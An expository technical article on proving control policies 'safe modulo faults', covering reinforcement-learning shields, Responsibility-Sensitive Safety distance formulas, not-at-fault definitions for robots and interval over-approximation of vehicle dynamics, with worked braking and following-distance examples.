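# Safety guarantees for control policies under over-approximated dynamics models and faults

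## What "safe modulo faults" means

A control policy is a rule that chooses a machine's action, such as how hard a car brakes or which way a drone turns, based on the machine's situation. Engineers who put such policies into cars, aircraft and robots would like to prove that nothing forbidden will ever happen, but they can rarely do so without conditions. They can often prove that a policy is *safe modulo faults*, meaning that it keeps the system out of forbidden situations in every run that contains no fault. A fault is behaviour that the stated assumptions exclude, and "modulo" is a mathematical term for "leaving aside". Much of the work of making or judging such a claim goes into the list of exclusions.

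### States, actions and runs

Control theory describes a machine and its surroundings by a *state*, a list of numbers sufficient to work out what may happen next. At each time step, the policy maps the state to an *action*. The *dynamics* then give the next state from the current state and the actions of the machine and any other agents. Repeating this step produces a *trajectory*, or run, which is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The *safe set* contains the states in which nothing forbidden, such as a collision, has happened. A run is safe if all its states are in the safe set.

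*Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, an undated draft by Inala, Ma and colleagues, models a self-driving car that meets one other road user, either a human driver or a pedestrian. The state consists of eight numbers: two coordinates, a speed and a heading for each of them. Each chooses a steering angle and an acceleration within fixed limits. The safe set contains the states in which the two are at least a fixed distance apart.

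A much smaller example shows how the proofs work. A car travels at 12 m/s towards a fixed barrier. Its state consists of the gap to the barrier in metres and its speed, and time advances in one-second steps. In each step, the policy either holds the speed or brakes fully. The gap shrinks by the distance the car would cover in one second at the speed it had at the start of the step. This slightly overstates how far a braking car travels, which makes the model cautious. Full braking reduces the speed by 3 to 5 m/s per step, but never below zero. The exact reduction depends on tyres, load and road, and nobody knows it in advance. The car is safe while the gap is not negative. The example leaves open how large the gap must be when the car starts to brake.

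### Why a learned policy comes without a guarantee

Many policies are now trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on a policy that earns a high expected total reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method does not guarantee safety during or after training. During training, the program has to explore by trying actions whose consequences are still unknown. Designers can penalize unsafe actions, but even after exploration ends, the best action the program has found is not guaranteed to be safe.

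Part of the reason is the training objective. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a common set-up in which goal states earn a positive reward, unsafe states earn a large negative one, and training maximises the expected discounted sum. Because that expected sum is an average, other rewards can outweigh the penalty for a rare crash. The trained neural network also only approximates the best policy for that sum.

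Test mileage can show that one car crashes less often than another, but not that a car will never crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and ask for a thousandfold improvement, a probability p of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose a car has exactly that probability and its makers test it for 1/p hours, which is a billion hours or some thirty billion miles. The chance that they see no such accident is (1 − p) raised to the power 1/p, which is at least e⁻², or about 14 per cent, and is nearer 37 per cent for small p. A clean record would therefore not reliably distinguish this car from one that never crashes. The paper also argues that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

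### Why the guarantee has conditions

Unlike the barrier in the braking example, other road users move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it at any later time, and they show that no action in ordinary traffic meets this definition. If a car on a highway is surrounded by other cars, any of them can steer into it, and no manoeuvre of its own will prevent the collision. Every highway with more than two lanes produces such situations, so requiring the car to avoid them would amount to keeping it parked.

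A milder version of the problem arises with a single human. Inala and colleagues argue that if the robot treats the person as an adversary who may do anything, safety becomes impossible or the robot has to keep so far away that it does its job badly. Hardware raises the same difficulty, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that ignoring possible sensor and actuator failures is too optimistic, while assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. In the braking example, if the brakes may fail permanently at any moment, no gap is large enough for a car that is already moving. Someone therefore has to choose which human actions and hardware failures the proof will cover.

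### The claim written out

Write π for the policy, f for the dynamics, S for the safe set and X₀ for a given set of start states. Let w = (w₀, w₁, …) stand for everything the policy does not choose, such as the actions of other drivers or the exact strength of the brakes, and let W be the set of all such behaviours that the assumptions allow. (What they allow may depend on the situation.) The policy is safe modulo faults if

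**for every x₀ in X₀, every w in W and every t ≥ 0: xₜ is in S, where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ).**

The definition requires every permitted run to be safe, so a policy that stops short of the barrier in all but one of a billion permitted runs does not meet it. Each run must also stay safe forever, so simulating a few seconds ahead does not prove that a policy meets the definition.

The guarantee applies only to starting states in X₀, because no policy can prevent a crash when a car is one metre from a wall at full speed. Inala and colleagues restrict X₀ to states from which the robot and human can together remain safe indefinitely. In their driving example, both are stationary at the start.

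W encodes the assumptions. A run outside W contains a fault, and the definition does not require it to be safe, so the car may or may not crash. The part of the run before the fault is often still covered. If the assumptions hold for the first forty steps, and those steps could have continued without a fault, then they also begin a run in W, so every state in them is safe.

Shrinking W makes the claim easier to prove but less useful. If no real run satisfies the assumptions, the claim is true of every policy, so it provides no evidence that a particular policy is safe. For example, a proof that assumes brakes deliver 3 to 5 m/s² doesn't apply to a car on sheet ice, where braking is weaker than that.

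The draft's own experiments show the gap between assumed and actual behaviour. The draft adds an online safety check, backed by a proof, to an aggressive driving controller. The combination was always safe against simulated humans. When 18 people steered the other vehicle from a keyboard, some runs ended unsafely. A hand-built controller without a proof had a somewhat better safety record, though it took much longer to reach its goal. The draft sets its assumptions aggressively, using the simulated humans as a guide. If the theorem and the code are both right, the people in the unsafe runs did something that the assumptions excluded.

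### Fault without blame

The phrase comes from work on robots that share space with people. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021), by Jeevana Priya Inala and colleagues, starts from *backup actions* that they believe a person always considers taking to avoid an accident, such as braking before running into the vehicle ahead. The robot's safety is conditional on the person taking these actions when necessary. A fault occurs when the person does not, and the term is not meant to assign blame.

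The undated draft, which is apparently earlier, does use it that way, saying that the human "would be at fault" if the robot acts safely according to the assumptions and an accident still happens. The model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also formalises a legal idea, the *duty of care*, which is the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, even if it cannot always avoid being in one.

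A proof should treat a fault neutrally, as a broken assumption, because whether a run satisfies a written assumption is a question of fact. A child who runs into the road after a ball may break an assumption about pedestrians, but nobody blames the child. Blame is also hard to reduce to simple rules. The car that hits another from behind is normally responsible, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe two cars driving slowly uphill, where the front car starts to roll backwards into the one behind. Courts and customs settle such cases, and their answers change over time.

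### Three uses of the word

Engineers and computer scientists use "fault" to mean at least three things, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a proof covers.

In an *agent fault*, another agent breaks the proof's assumptions, for example when a driver cuts into the robot's lane although the proof assumed he would stay in his own. The braking example has no other agent, so an agent fault would require someone to interfere, for example by pushing the barrier towards the car.

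A *component fault* lies inside the machine. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) supplies the standard vocabulary. A *failure* occurs when a system's service departs from correct service; an *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure; a *fault* is the actual or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never become visible from outside the system. For example, a leaking brake line is a fault, the low pressure when the brakes go on is an error, and the failure is that the car decelerates at only 2 m/s², less than its specification requires. The car industry calls this subject functional safety and covers it in a separate standard, ISO 26262. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car in perfect working order can still crash because of bad logic in its code.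 Their proofs concern that logic and assume that hardware and software run without error.

A third usage, from research on automated planning, applies "fault" to bad decisions by the policy. Jain and colleagues define a *policy fault* as a decision that may take the system from a state where danger is avoidable to one where it is not. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) formalizes this with a value function. The value of a policy π at a state s is 1 if s is a forbidden state; otherwise it is the largest value among all the states that may follow when the policy acts. A value of 0 means that the policy can never reach a forbidden state from s. A state is safe in this stronger sense if at least one policy has value 0 there. The pair (s, π(s)) is a fault if s is safe but some possible next state is not.

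Under this definition, a policy commits no fault if an object crashes into the car and no policy could have prevented it. A policy that accelerates towards a wall does commit a fault, and the definition also identifies which decision was the fault. It is the one that gave up the last guaranteed way to avoid the crash. Earlier decisions don't count, even if this policy had been heading for the crash since the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier and a better policy would have avoided it from any state since then. In the braking example, the fault occurs before the crash, at the step in which the car holds its speed although, one second later, even full braking might not stop it in time.

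A guarantee modulo faults sets aside agent and component faults, but it must rule out policy faults. If the start state is safe in the stronger sense and the policy commits no fault in any permitted run, then every possible next state is also safe, as is every state after that, so the policy never reaches a forbidden state. Conversely, if a policy avoids every forbidden state, then it never commits a fault, because each state it visits is safe as long as the policy is followed from there.

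### Models that contain more than the real system

A safety proof is about a model, and no model matches a real car exactly. The usual remedy is an *over-approximated model*, which returns a set of possible next states instead of a single one. The set is meant to include every state the real system could reach next, and *containment* is the assumption that it always does. Under that assumption, if every state in the set is safe, the real next state is safe too, even though nobody knows which one it will be. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) states the same inference in terms of outputs, the quantities an observer can measure: the real system cannot reach any output that the model cannot reach.

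A set that is too large makes the car brake earlier than necessary or makes the proof fail even though the policy is safe, whereas a set that is too small leaves a valid proof that doesn't apply to the real car. Whether a mismatch counts as a failure of containment or a component fault depends on what the guarantee's owner has promised. Suppose the model allows braking of 3 to 5 m/s² and the real car manages only 2. If the guarantee assumed that the brakes work to specification, this is a component fault. If it claimed that the model covers the car on every road and in any condition, the model was wrong.

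Containment also underlies the *shield*, a component that lets a policy's action through if it passes a safety check and otherwise replaces it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the idea to learned policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). It is appealing because the proof can focus on the shield and treat the learned policy as a black box. The check has to look well ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge. The shield therefore needs a conservative model of the real system, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that it cannot protect against something that matters for safety if the model omits it. The shield also needs a way to evaluate whether an action is safe in a given state, which *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as an important assumption of the approach. Before allowing the car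 in the example another second at 12 m/s, the shield would have to check whether the weakest permitted braking would still stop the car in time afterwards.

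## Deciding what counts as a fault

When another driver replaces the barrier in the braking example, the proof must specify what that driver may do. The survey *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes two extremes, an adversary who may do anything and traffic in which all other vehicles deterministically obey every rule. A guarantee based on the second assumption covers very little real traffic. Published definitions of an agent fault lie between these extremes and depend on what a driver wants, the rules of the road, or whether the robot was moving.

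### A driver who wants to avoid a crash

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* defines faults through the human's intentions. The robot and the human act in turn, and the human plans pessimistically. For each plan h of their own, they consider the worst that the robot might do, out of a set A of robot actions they anticipate. The value of the plan is

**J(h) = the minimum, over robot action sequences drawn from A, of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,**

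where rₜ is the human's reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The human picks a plan with the highest value. The robot knows neither the rewards nor the set A, so the guarantee rests on three weaker assumptions:

1. The human's reward is minus infinity for any step that touches an unsafe state.
2. The set A contains the robot's backup action, such as braking gently in a straight line.
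3. If every plan open to the human has value minus infinity, so that none guarantees safety, the human takes some action from a known *backup set*.

The human wants to avoid unsafe states but may otherwise have any goal, including getting through the junction first. The human also doesn't have to plan well, since any plan with a value above minus infinity will do, even one picked at random. In the driving experiments, the robot's backup action is to decelerate by one unit without steering. The human's backup set contains every deceleration between half a unit and one unit, combined with steering of up to 18 degrees either way.

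Suppose a driver behind the robot expects gentle braking and regards a crash as infinitely bad. He then keeps a gap in which he could stop. If he chooses to follow more closely, he commits an agent fault, even if nobody brakes. If the robot cuts in and removes that gap, he may have no safe plan left, and the guarantee then relies on him to brake by at least half a unit. A driver who freezes or is looking at his phone breaks that assumption. The infinite penalty is also a strong idealisation, because it rules out drivers who accept a small risk of a crash to save a minute, as people do when they overtake on a bend.

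The designer cannot know exactly what people anticipate or how they react, but a proof remains valid if the set of anticipated robot actions it uses is smaller than the real one. Suppose drivers expect a robot to brake gently, brake hard or pull onto the shoulder. A proof that relies only on gentle braking still applies to them. However, the robot then gives up the other two manoeuvres as fallbacks and must avoid any situation that gentle braking alone cannot resolve.

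The human's backup set, by contrast, can be larger than the real one without invalidating the guarantee. If cornered drivers always brake at 4 m/s² or more and the designer allows for anything from 2 m/s² upwards, the proof also covers some reactions that never occur. The robot then has to leave twice as much room, because a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and 100 metres at 2 m/s². If the designer enlarges the set to include every possible action, the human becomes an unrestricted adversary again. A set that omits reactions that do occur invalidates the guarantee, for example if the designer assumes that drivers will expect a swerve that in fact surprises them, or brake harder than they do.

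The right backup action also depends on where the robot is. Stopping in a highway lane is more dangerous than stopping on the shoulder, so the designer can make the robot pull over first. The paper also tests a backup action for junctions that makes the robot clear the crossing before braking. In simulation, the robot took slightly longer to reach its goal but never stopped in the junction.

### Rules of the road as a contract

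*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, is the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It draws the line with traffic rules instead of a theory of what drivers want. It formalises five pieces of common sense:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
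5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes how to express these mathematically. For each driving scenario, such as following another car in a single lane, the designer writes down a *safety condition* and a *proper response*. The safety condition uses only present quantities, such as positions and speeds, so the car can check it instantly. The proper response is a control strategy that typically brings the car to a halt. The designer must then prove that if the condition holds when the car starts the response, no collision follows.

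The five rules work as a contract. The proof assumes that other vehicles follow them, and the designer must also show that the proper response follows them, so that others can rely on it. Hasuo acknowledges that this second argument is informal because the rules have no exact mathematical form.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, the safety condition is a minimum gap. Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and during that time it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The safe distance is

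**d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),**

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it responds, then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

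The formula compares only the cars' final positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision on the way. It does so by assuming that b is smaller than B. In the worst case, the front car then loses speed faster than the rear car from the start, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within ρ and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over these episodes that the rear car never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than B or drives backwards. They extend the argument to roads with several lanes and show that no cars collide if every car responds properly.

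### The price of covering more

The contract excludes a front car that brakes harder than B, even if its brakes are capable of it. Hasuo's example is a car that stops suddenly because a comet hits it. To include a front car that stops instantly, the designer sets B to infinity, which removes the last term of the formula and raises the safe distance from 56.5 to 81.5 metres. The follower must then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally this way.

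| Hardest lead braking that the proof covers | Safe gap at 20 m/s | Time to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 41.5 m | 2.1 s |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 3.1 s |
| Instant stop | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |

If all cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the safe gap, one lane can carry about 1,170 cars per hour when the proof covers braking of up to 8 m/s², and about 830 when it covers instant stops.

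Better equipment can shorten the gap without excluding any behaviour by others. Hasuo cites example values that match those above except for a response time of 0.3 seconds, which gives a safe distance of 34.1 metres at 20 m/s. The faster response shortens the gap by about 22 metres, more than lowering the lead vehicle's assumed braking from 8 to 5 m/s² would.

Suppose the follower keeps its 56.5-metre gap and the lead car commits a fault by braking at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The guarantee then does not apply, whether or not the cars collide. The lead car stops after 20 metres, which leaves the follower 76.5 metres to stop. If the follower accelerates during its one-second response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 81.5 metres and hits the lead car at about 6 m/s. If it holds its speed for that second and then brakes at the same rate, it stops after 70 metres, with 6.5 metres to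 spare.

The right values of B and b also depend on the vehicle and on whether the road is dry, wet or icy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

### Priority, pedestrians and other people's mistakes

Under RSS, the same movement can be a fault in one place and expected behaviour in another. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, so a car has to allow for someone standing in the road to step in any direction. A pedestrian who accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second delay and then brakes at the same rate can move 50 centimetres before stopping, and the car must be able to stay outside that radius. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that they will stay on the pavement and can drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car must brake if it still has a safe distance, even though its light is green,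 but it is not responsible if it was already too close to stop.

Designers face a similar choice about areas a car cannot see. They could assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. This covers every case, but it makes the car too defensive to drive naturally.

If another driver is at fault for not responding properly and a collision is coming, the car must still look for an evasive manoeuvre. It predicts that the other driver will carry on as before, and it must carry out the manoeuvre if that would avoid the collision without breaking its obligations to anyone else. This duty gives some protection in runs that contain a fault, but no guarantee, because such a manoeuvre may not exist or the other driver may not behave as predicted.

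### Never at fault while standing still

A simpler definition comes from robot motion planning. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) define a robot as *not at fault* if it is stationary, even when something hits it, or if it is moving and does not touch any obstacle.

This definition does not require other people to brake, pay attention or follow traffic rules. But the robot must sense every obstacle within a certain radius, and obstacles must have a maximum speed. The predicted region must contain all of them at each moment of the planning period. Vaskov and colleagues leave these predictions to other research. Given the predictions, their planner ends every trajectory with a stop. If the planner cannot find a new trajectory in time, the robot carries out the stop from the last one. Once it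 is stationary, the robot satisfies the definition indefinitely.

Vaskov and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could satisfy the definition by never moving. Their planner, however, steered past moving obstacles without being at fault in thousands of simulations and in demonstrations with a Segway and a small electric vehicle.

A more serious weakness is that the robot may stop where nobody can avoid hitting it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) warn of this in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, where they call this kind of guarantee *passive safety*. They also prove a stricter property, *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to leave moving obstacles enough room to avoid the collision themselves.

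The stricter property requires additional assumptions about other people, and a driver can break any of them. For passive safety, which ignores what happens after the robot stops, Mitsch and colleagues assume only an upper bound on how fast obstacles move. Being friendly also requires a lower bound on how hard obstacles can brake and an upper bound on how long they take to react.

Later planners have kept the simple version. *REFINE* (2022) and *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) both adopt it for simplicity and mention a variant that leaves surrounding vehicles time to stop. The 2024 paper adds that stopping may itself be unsafe.

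The benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar idea to score driving software. A collision does not count against a car that is stationary, or that is hit from behind by another vehicle while keeping its lane. It does count if the car drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead. Most sideways contacts count only if the car was changing lanes. Any contact with a vulnerable road user counts, even if the car is stationary.

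### The same manoeuvre under each definition

Suppose a robot pulls out of a side road and stops in a lane where a car is approaching at 20 m/s, 40 metres away. The driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². He travels 20 metres before braking and needs another 50 to stop, so he hits the robot.

Under the two clauses of Vaskov and colleagues, the robot is not at fault, because it was standing still. Passive friendly safety would have forbidden the manoeuvre, because the driver needed 70 metres to stop. RSS would also have forbidden it. With the values used above, the safe distance to a stationary vehicle is 81.5 metres, and the robot entered the priority lane when the driver was less than half that distance away, without waiting to be given right of way.

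Under the assumptions in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, whether the robot may pull out depends on the backup set. If the set includes braking at 4 m/s², the driver needs at least 50 metres to stop, even without a delay, so the robot has to wait. If the designer decides that drivers facing a collision always brake at 8 m/s² or more, 25 metres are enough, again without a delay. The robot may then pull out, and a driver who brakes at 4 m/s² is at fault.

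RSS needs separate conditions and responses for each kind of scenario. Hasuo expects a comprehensive set to take enormous effort, since there are many scenarios and even a simple one requires a nontrivial proof. Backup sets are quicker to write down, and they apply wherever the designer believes people react in the assumed way. However, they don't include priority unless the designer adds it.

### Lawful behaviour as the line

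Several groups use traffic law to decide what counts as a fault. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines *legal safety* as the vehicle never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a formal check to filter driving decisions proposed by a large language model, gives the same type of guarantee. It covers all behaviour by others that is consistent with the traffic rules and modelling assumptions it adopts.

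Someone still has to turn the law into mathematics, even if it sounds more objective than a designer's choice of backup set. According to *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022), the formal versions rarely cover more than driving direction and safe distance, and real traffic rules are much harder to formalise than they look. People also routinely break the law. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) recommends that a car assume lawful behaviour to keep its predictions manageable, while watching for signs that someone is about to break a rule.

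Designers can also expect different things of different road users. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) considers a car that merges onto a highway in front of one already in the lane. It assumes a narrower range of steering and acceleration for the car in the lane, because that car should not bear equal responsibility for avoiding a collision. The merging car keeps its full control range but has a speed cap. These limits noticeably change which states count as unsafe.

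A system can also have more than one boundary between faults and ordinary behaviour. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) studies a car that has to cross traffic and pull over at a given spot. As long as the other cars hold their speed, one rule guarantees that the car will reach the spot without a collision. If another car changes speed, the system falls back on the RSS distance rule, which still guarantees that there will be no collision but not that the car will reach the spot. A change of speed is therefore a fault for the stronger guarantee and ordinary behaviour for the weaker one. This seems a better design than relying on a single strict assumption, because the car stays safe under the most common departures from that assumption, even if it may not reach the spot.

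### Who answers for the assumptions

If a proof assumes that everyone always gets out of the robot's way, even a policy that drives straight at its goal without looking would count as safe. Few people would accept such a proof, but the choice of backup set can cause the same problem less visibly. When the designer removes all braking below 8 m/s² from the set, the robot may pull out at half the distance, even though the wording of the theorem stays the same.

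*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* makes the designer responsible for ensuring that reasonable drivers satisfy the assumptions. The designer should bear that responsibility, but is not neutral about what to assume. Narrow assumptions let the car drive less cautiously and make it more likely that, if there is a crash, someone else violated them. Hasuo counts a clear boundary of responsibility among the benefits of RSS, since uncertain liability discourages manufacturers from deploying automated cars. Manufacturers therefore have a direct interest in where that boundary lies, which is a good reason to let regulators or standards bodies set the numerical limits in the assumptions.

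RSS also requires each car to obey the rules it expects others to obey. This excludes the rule "everyone else yields", because two cars that both rely on it will collide when they meet at a crossing. The requirement does not help when every car assumes a maximum braking rate that is too low. If all cars assume that nobody brakes harder than 5 m/s², they all follow at 41.5 metres, and the guarantee no longer covers the car behind when the car ahead makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

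Judging whether an assumption is realistic or merely convenient requires evidence about what people do, such as trials with real drivers, and a decision about how rare a fault must be before it is acceptable to leave it out. The proof provides neither, and none of the three definitions sets that threshold.

### Learning from traffic how drivers share responsibility

Recordings of traffic are one source of such evidence. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) defines responsibility as the extent to which a driver departs from what they would like to do in order to keep everyone safe. Each driver i has a weight γᵢ, and the model picks the actions that minimise the weighted sum of squared departures while satisfying a safety constraint. A higher weight penalises a driver's departures more heavily, so that driver carries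 less of the responsibility. Suppose two cars with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 must brake by a combined 3 m/s² to stay safe. Leaving aside some smaller terms in the model, the first car brakes by 0.6 m/s² and the second by 2.4 m/s².

Nobody can observe these weights directly, so Remy and colleagues train a neural network to estimate them from up to three seconds of traffic. An optimisation step converts the weights into accelerations, and training adjusts the network until these accelerations match the recorded ones. The network outputs a probability distribution because the same scene can end with either driver giving way.

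The method was tested on five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection, about 30,000 data points. Over one second, the predicted positions were off by 0.18 to 0.22 metres on average, depending on the version of the model. The error was 0.41 metres when assuming that each driver pursues their preferred speed, and 0.14 metres for a network that predicts accelerations directly. The model with weights is therefore somewhat less accurate than the network, but its results are easier to interpret. In one scene, a car that reached the intersection after another took on more of the responsibility as it got closer, as most people would expect.

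Remy and colleagues had no true values to compare the weights against, so they could check them only indirectly, through predicted movements and their own intuition. Most of the recorded cars were travelling at a nearly constant speed, and two versions of the model learned to give every driver the same weight in every scene. More varied data may fix that. A larger problem is that safety proofs depend on what drivers can be relied on to do every time, and the model describes only what they tend to do. Recordings like these could show that drivers often share the braking where a proof assumes that only one of them brakes, but five minutes of data from one intersection cannot establish that a driver with no safe option left will always brake at 4 m/s².

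## Computing with an over-approximated model

Once the designer has decided which actions a proof must cover, the usual way to work out where they could lead is to start with a set of states and move the whole set forward one step at a time. Simulating the actions one by one doesn't work, because a driver who can brake at any rate between 2 and 8 m/s² has infinitely many options at every step.

### From one step to every step

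Let f be the real dynamics, x the current state, u_R the robot's action and u_H the human's. The over-approximated model F takes a set X of states, a set U_R of robot actions and a set U_H of human actions, and it returns a set of possible next states. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* states containment as a condition on F:

**f(x, u_R, u_H) ∈ F(X, U_R, U_H) for every x in X, every u_R in U_R and every u_H in U_H.**

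This condition covers a single step, and induction extends it to any number of steps. Let X₀ contain only the start state x₀, and let Xₜ₊₁ be F applied to Xₜ and the actions permitted at step t. The paper's lemma states that if the robot and the human always choose permitted actions, the real state xₜ is in Xₜ for every t. This holds at t = 0 because x₀ is in X₀. If xₜ is in Xₜ, the condition applies to xₜ and the two actions taken, so the next state is in F's output, which is Xₜ₊₁.

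If every state in the first k sets is safe, the real system is safe for k steps, whichever permitted actions the two agents choose. A failed check does not show that the policy is dangerous, because the real system may be unable to reach the unsafe state.

A model that gave exactly the reachable states would avoid such false alarms, but such a model is rarely available. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) explain in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. Engineers therefore accept sets of reachable states that are somewhat too large.

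### The braking example, step by step

The car in the braking example starts at 12 m/s and slows by 3 to 5 m/s each second. The model calculates the distance traveled in each second using the car's speed at the start of that second.

| Second | Possible speeds at its start | Most distance the model counts | Distance at a steady 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m/s | 12 m | 10.5 m |
| 2 | 7 to 9 m/s | 9 m | 7.5 m |
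| 3 | 2 to 6 m/s | 6 m | 4.5 m |
| 4 | 0 to 3 m/s | 3 m | 1.5 m |
| Total | | 30 m | 24 m |

According to the model, the car may need 30 metres to stop. In continuous time, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 12²/(2 × 3) = 24 metres. The difference of 6 metres comes entirely from the time steps. In each of the four seconds of braking, the car loses 3 m/s evenly, so it covers 1.5 metres less than it would at the speed it had when that second began.

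If the car starts at speed v and stops exactly at the end of a step of length τ, the model overestimates its braking distance by ½vτ. This excess grows with braking time. From 24 m/s, braking takes eight steps, and the model gives a distance of 108 metres instead of 96. Shorter steps reduce the excess. With steps of a tenth of a second, the model gives 24.6 metres for the car in the example, but the computer must compute 40 steps instead of four.

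The designer could also subtract the missing distance from each step, but this needs care in the step where the car stops. At 5 m/s², the third second begins at 2 m/s and the car stops after 0.4 metres. Subtracting half the deceleration, 2.5 metres, from the 2 metres the car would cover at constant speed would give −0.5 metres, so the model would no longer contain the real car's motion.

Using the car's speed at the end of each second would be a worse mistake. The total would be 9 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 18 metres, and a car that started braking 18 metres from the barrier could hit it at 6 m/s.

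### A model of two cars made of intervals

For its driving simulations, *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* describes each car by four intervals, one each for the coordinates x and y, the speed v and the heading θ. The heading interval runs from −θ_max to θ_max. In one time step, x changes by v cos θ, y by v sin θ, v by the acceleration a, and θ by v times the steering angle φ. The model replaces these changes with bounds.

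| Quantity | Interval after one step | Why it contains the real value |
|---|---|---|
| x | x_min − v_max to x_max + v_max | cos θ lies between −1 and 1, so x changes by at most v_max |
| y | y_min − v_max to y_max + v_max | The same holds for sin θ |
| v | max(v_min + a_min, 0) to max(v_max + a_max, 0) | The lowest speed and lowest acceleration give the lowest result, and the highest give the highest |
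| θ | −θ_max − v_max φ_max to θ_max + v_max φ_max | The product vφ is never larger than v_max φ_max |

The bounds on x, y and θ hold for any car with a non-negative speed. The bound on v holds only if a braking car stops at zero rather than reversing. The paper assumes this for the robot in its experiments, but its general formula for the dynamics allows negative speeds. Under that formula, a car with speed 0.5 and acceleration −1 would end up with speed −0.5, outside the interval. The proof therefore requires both the robot's car and the human's car to stop at zero when braking.

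The robot and the human act in turn, but each action changes only the four numbers that describe the agent's own car, so F can treat the cars separately. The robot's action set contains only its backup action. The human's action set has no upper limit on braking here, unlike the backup set in the experiments. The human's lowest possible speed therefore falls to zero after one step, so the model covers a driver who stops within that step.

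These intervals are wide because the bounds on x and y do not use the heading. If a car drives due east at 12 m/s from a known point, the model places it somewhere in a square 24 metres wide one second later, including points behind where it started. If it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, the square is 60 metres wide after four steps.

An advantage of the square's width is that it also contains every point the braking car passes during the second, so the model shows a possible collision even if two cars would hit each other between checks. A narrower box that used the heading would need a separate argument to cover the time between steps.

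### Abstract interpretation and the choice of shape

This way of computing belongs to *abstract interpretation*, a theory that computer scientists developed in the 1970s to prove properties of programs. The designer first chooses an *abstract domain*, a family of sets that a computer can each store as a few numbers. An abstraction function turns any set into a description from this family, and a concretisation function turns the description back into the set it stands for, which must contain the original. The human's accelerations can be described by a single upper bound, which stands for every acceleration at or below it. An *abstract transformer* calculates with these descriptions, and its result must stand for at least every state that the real operation can produce. The containment condition makes F an abstract transformer for f.

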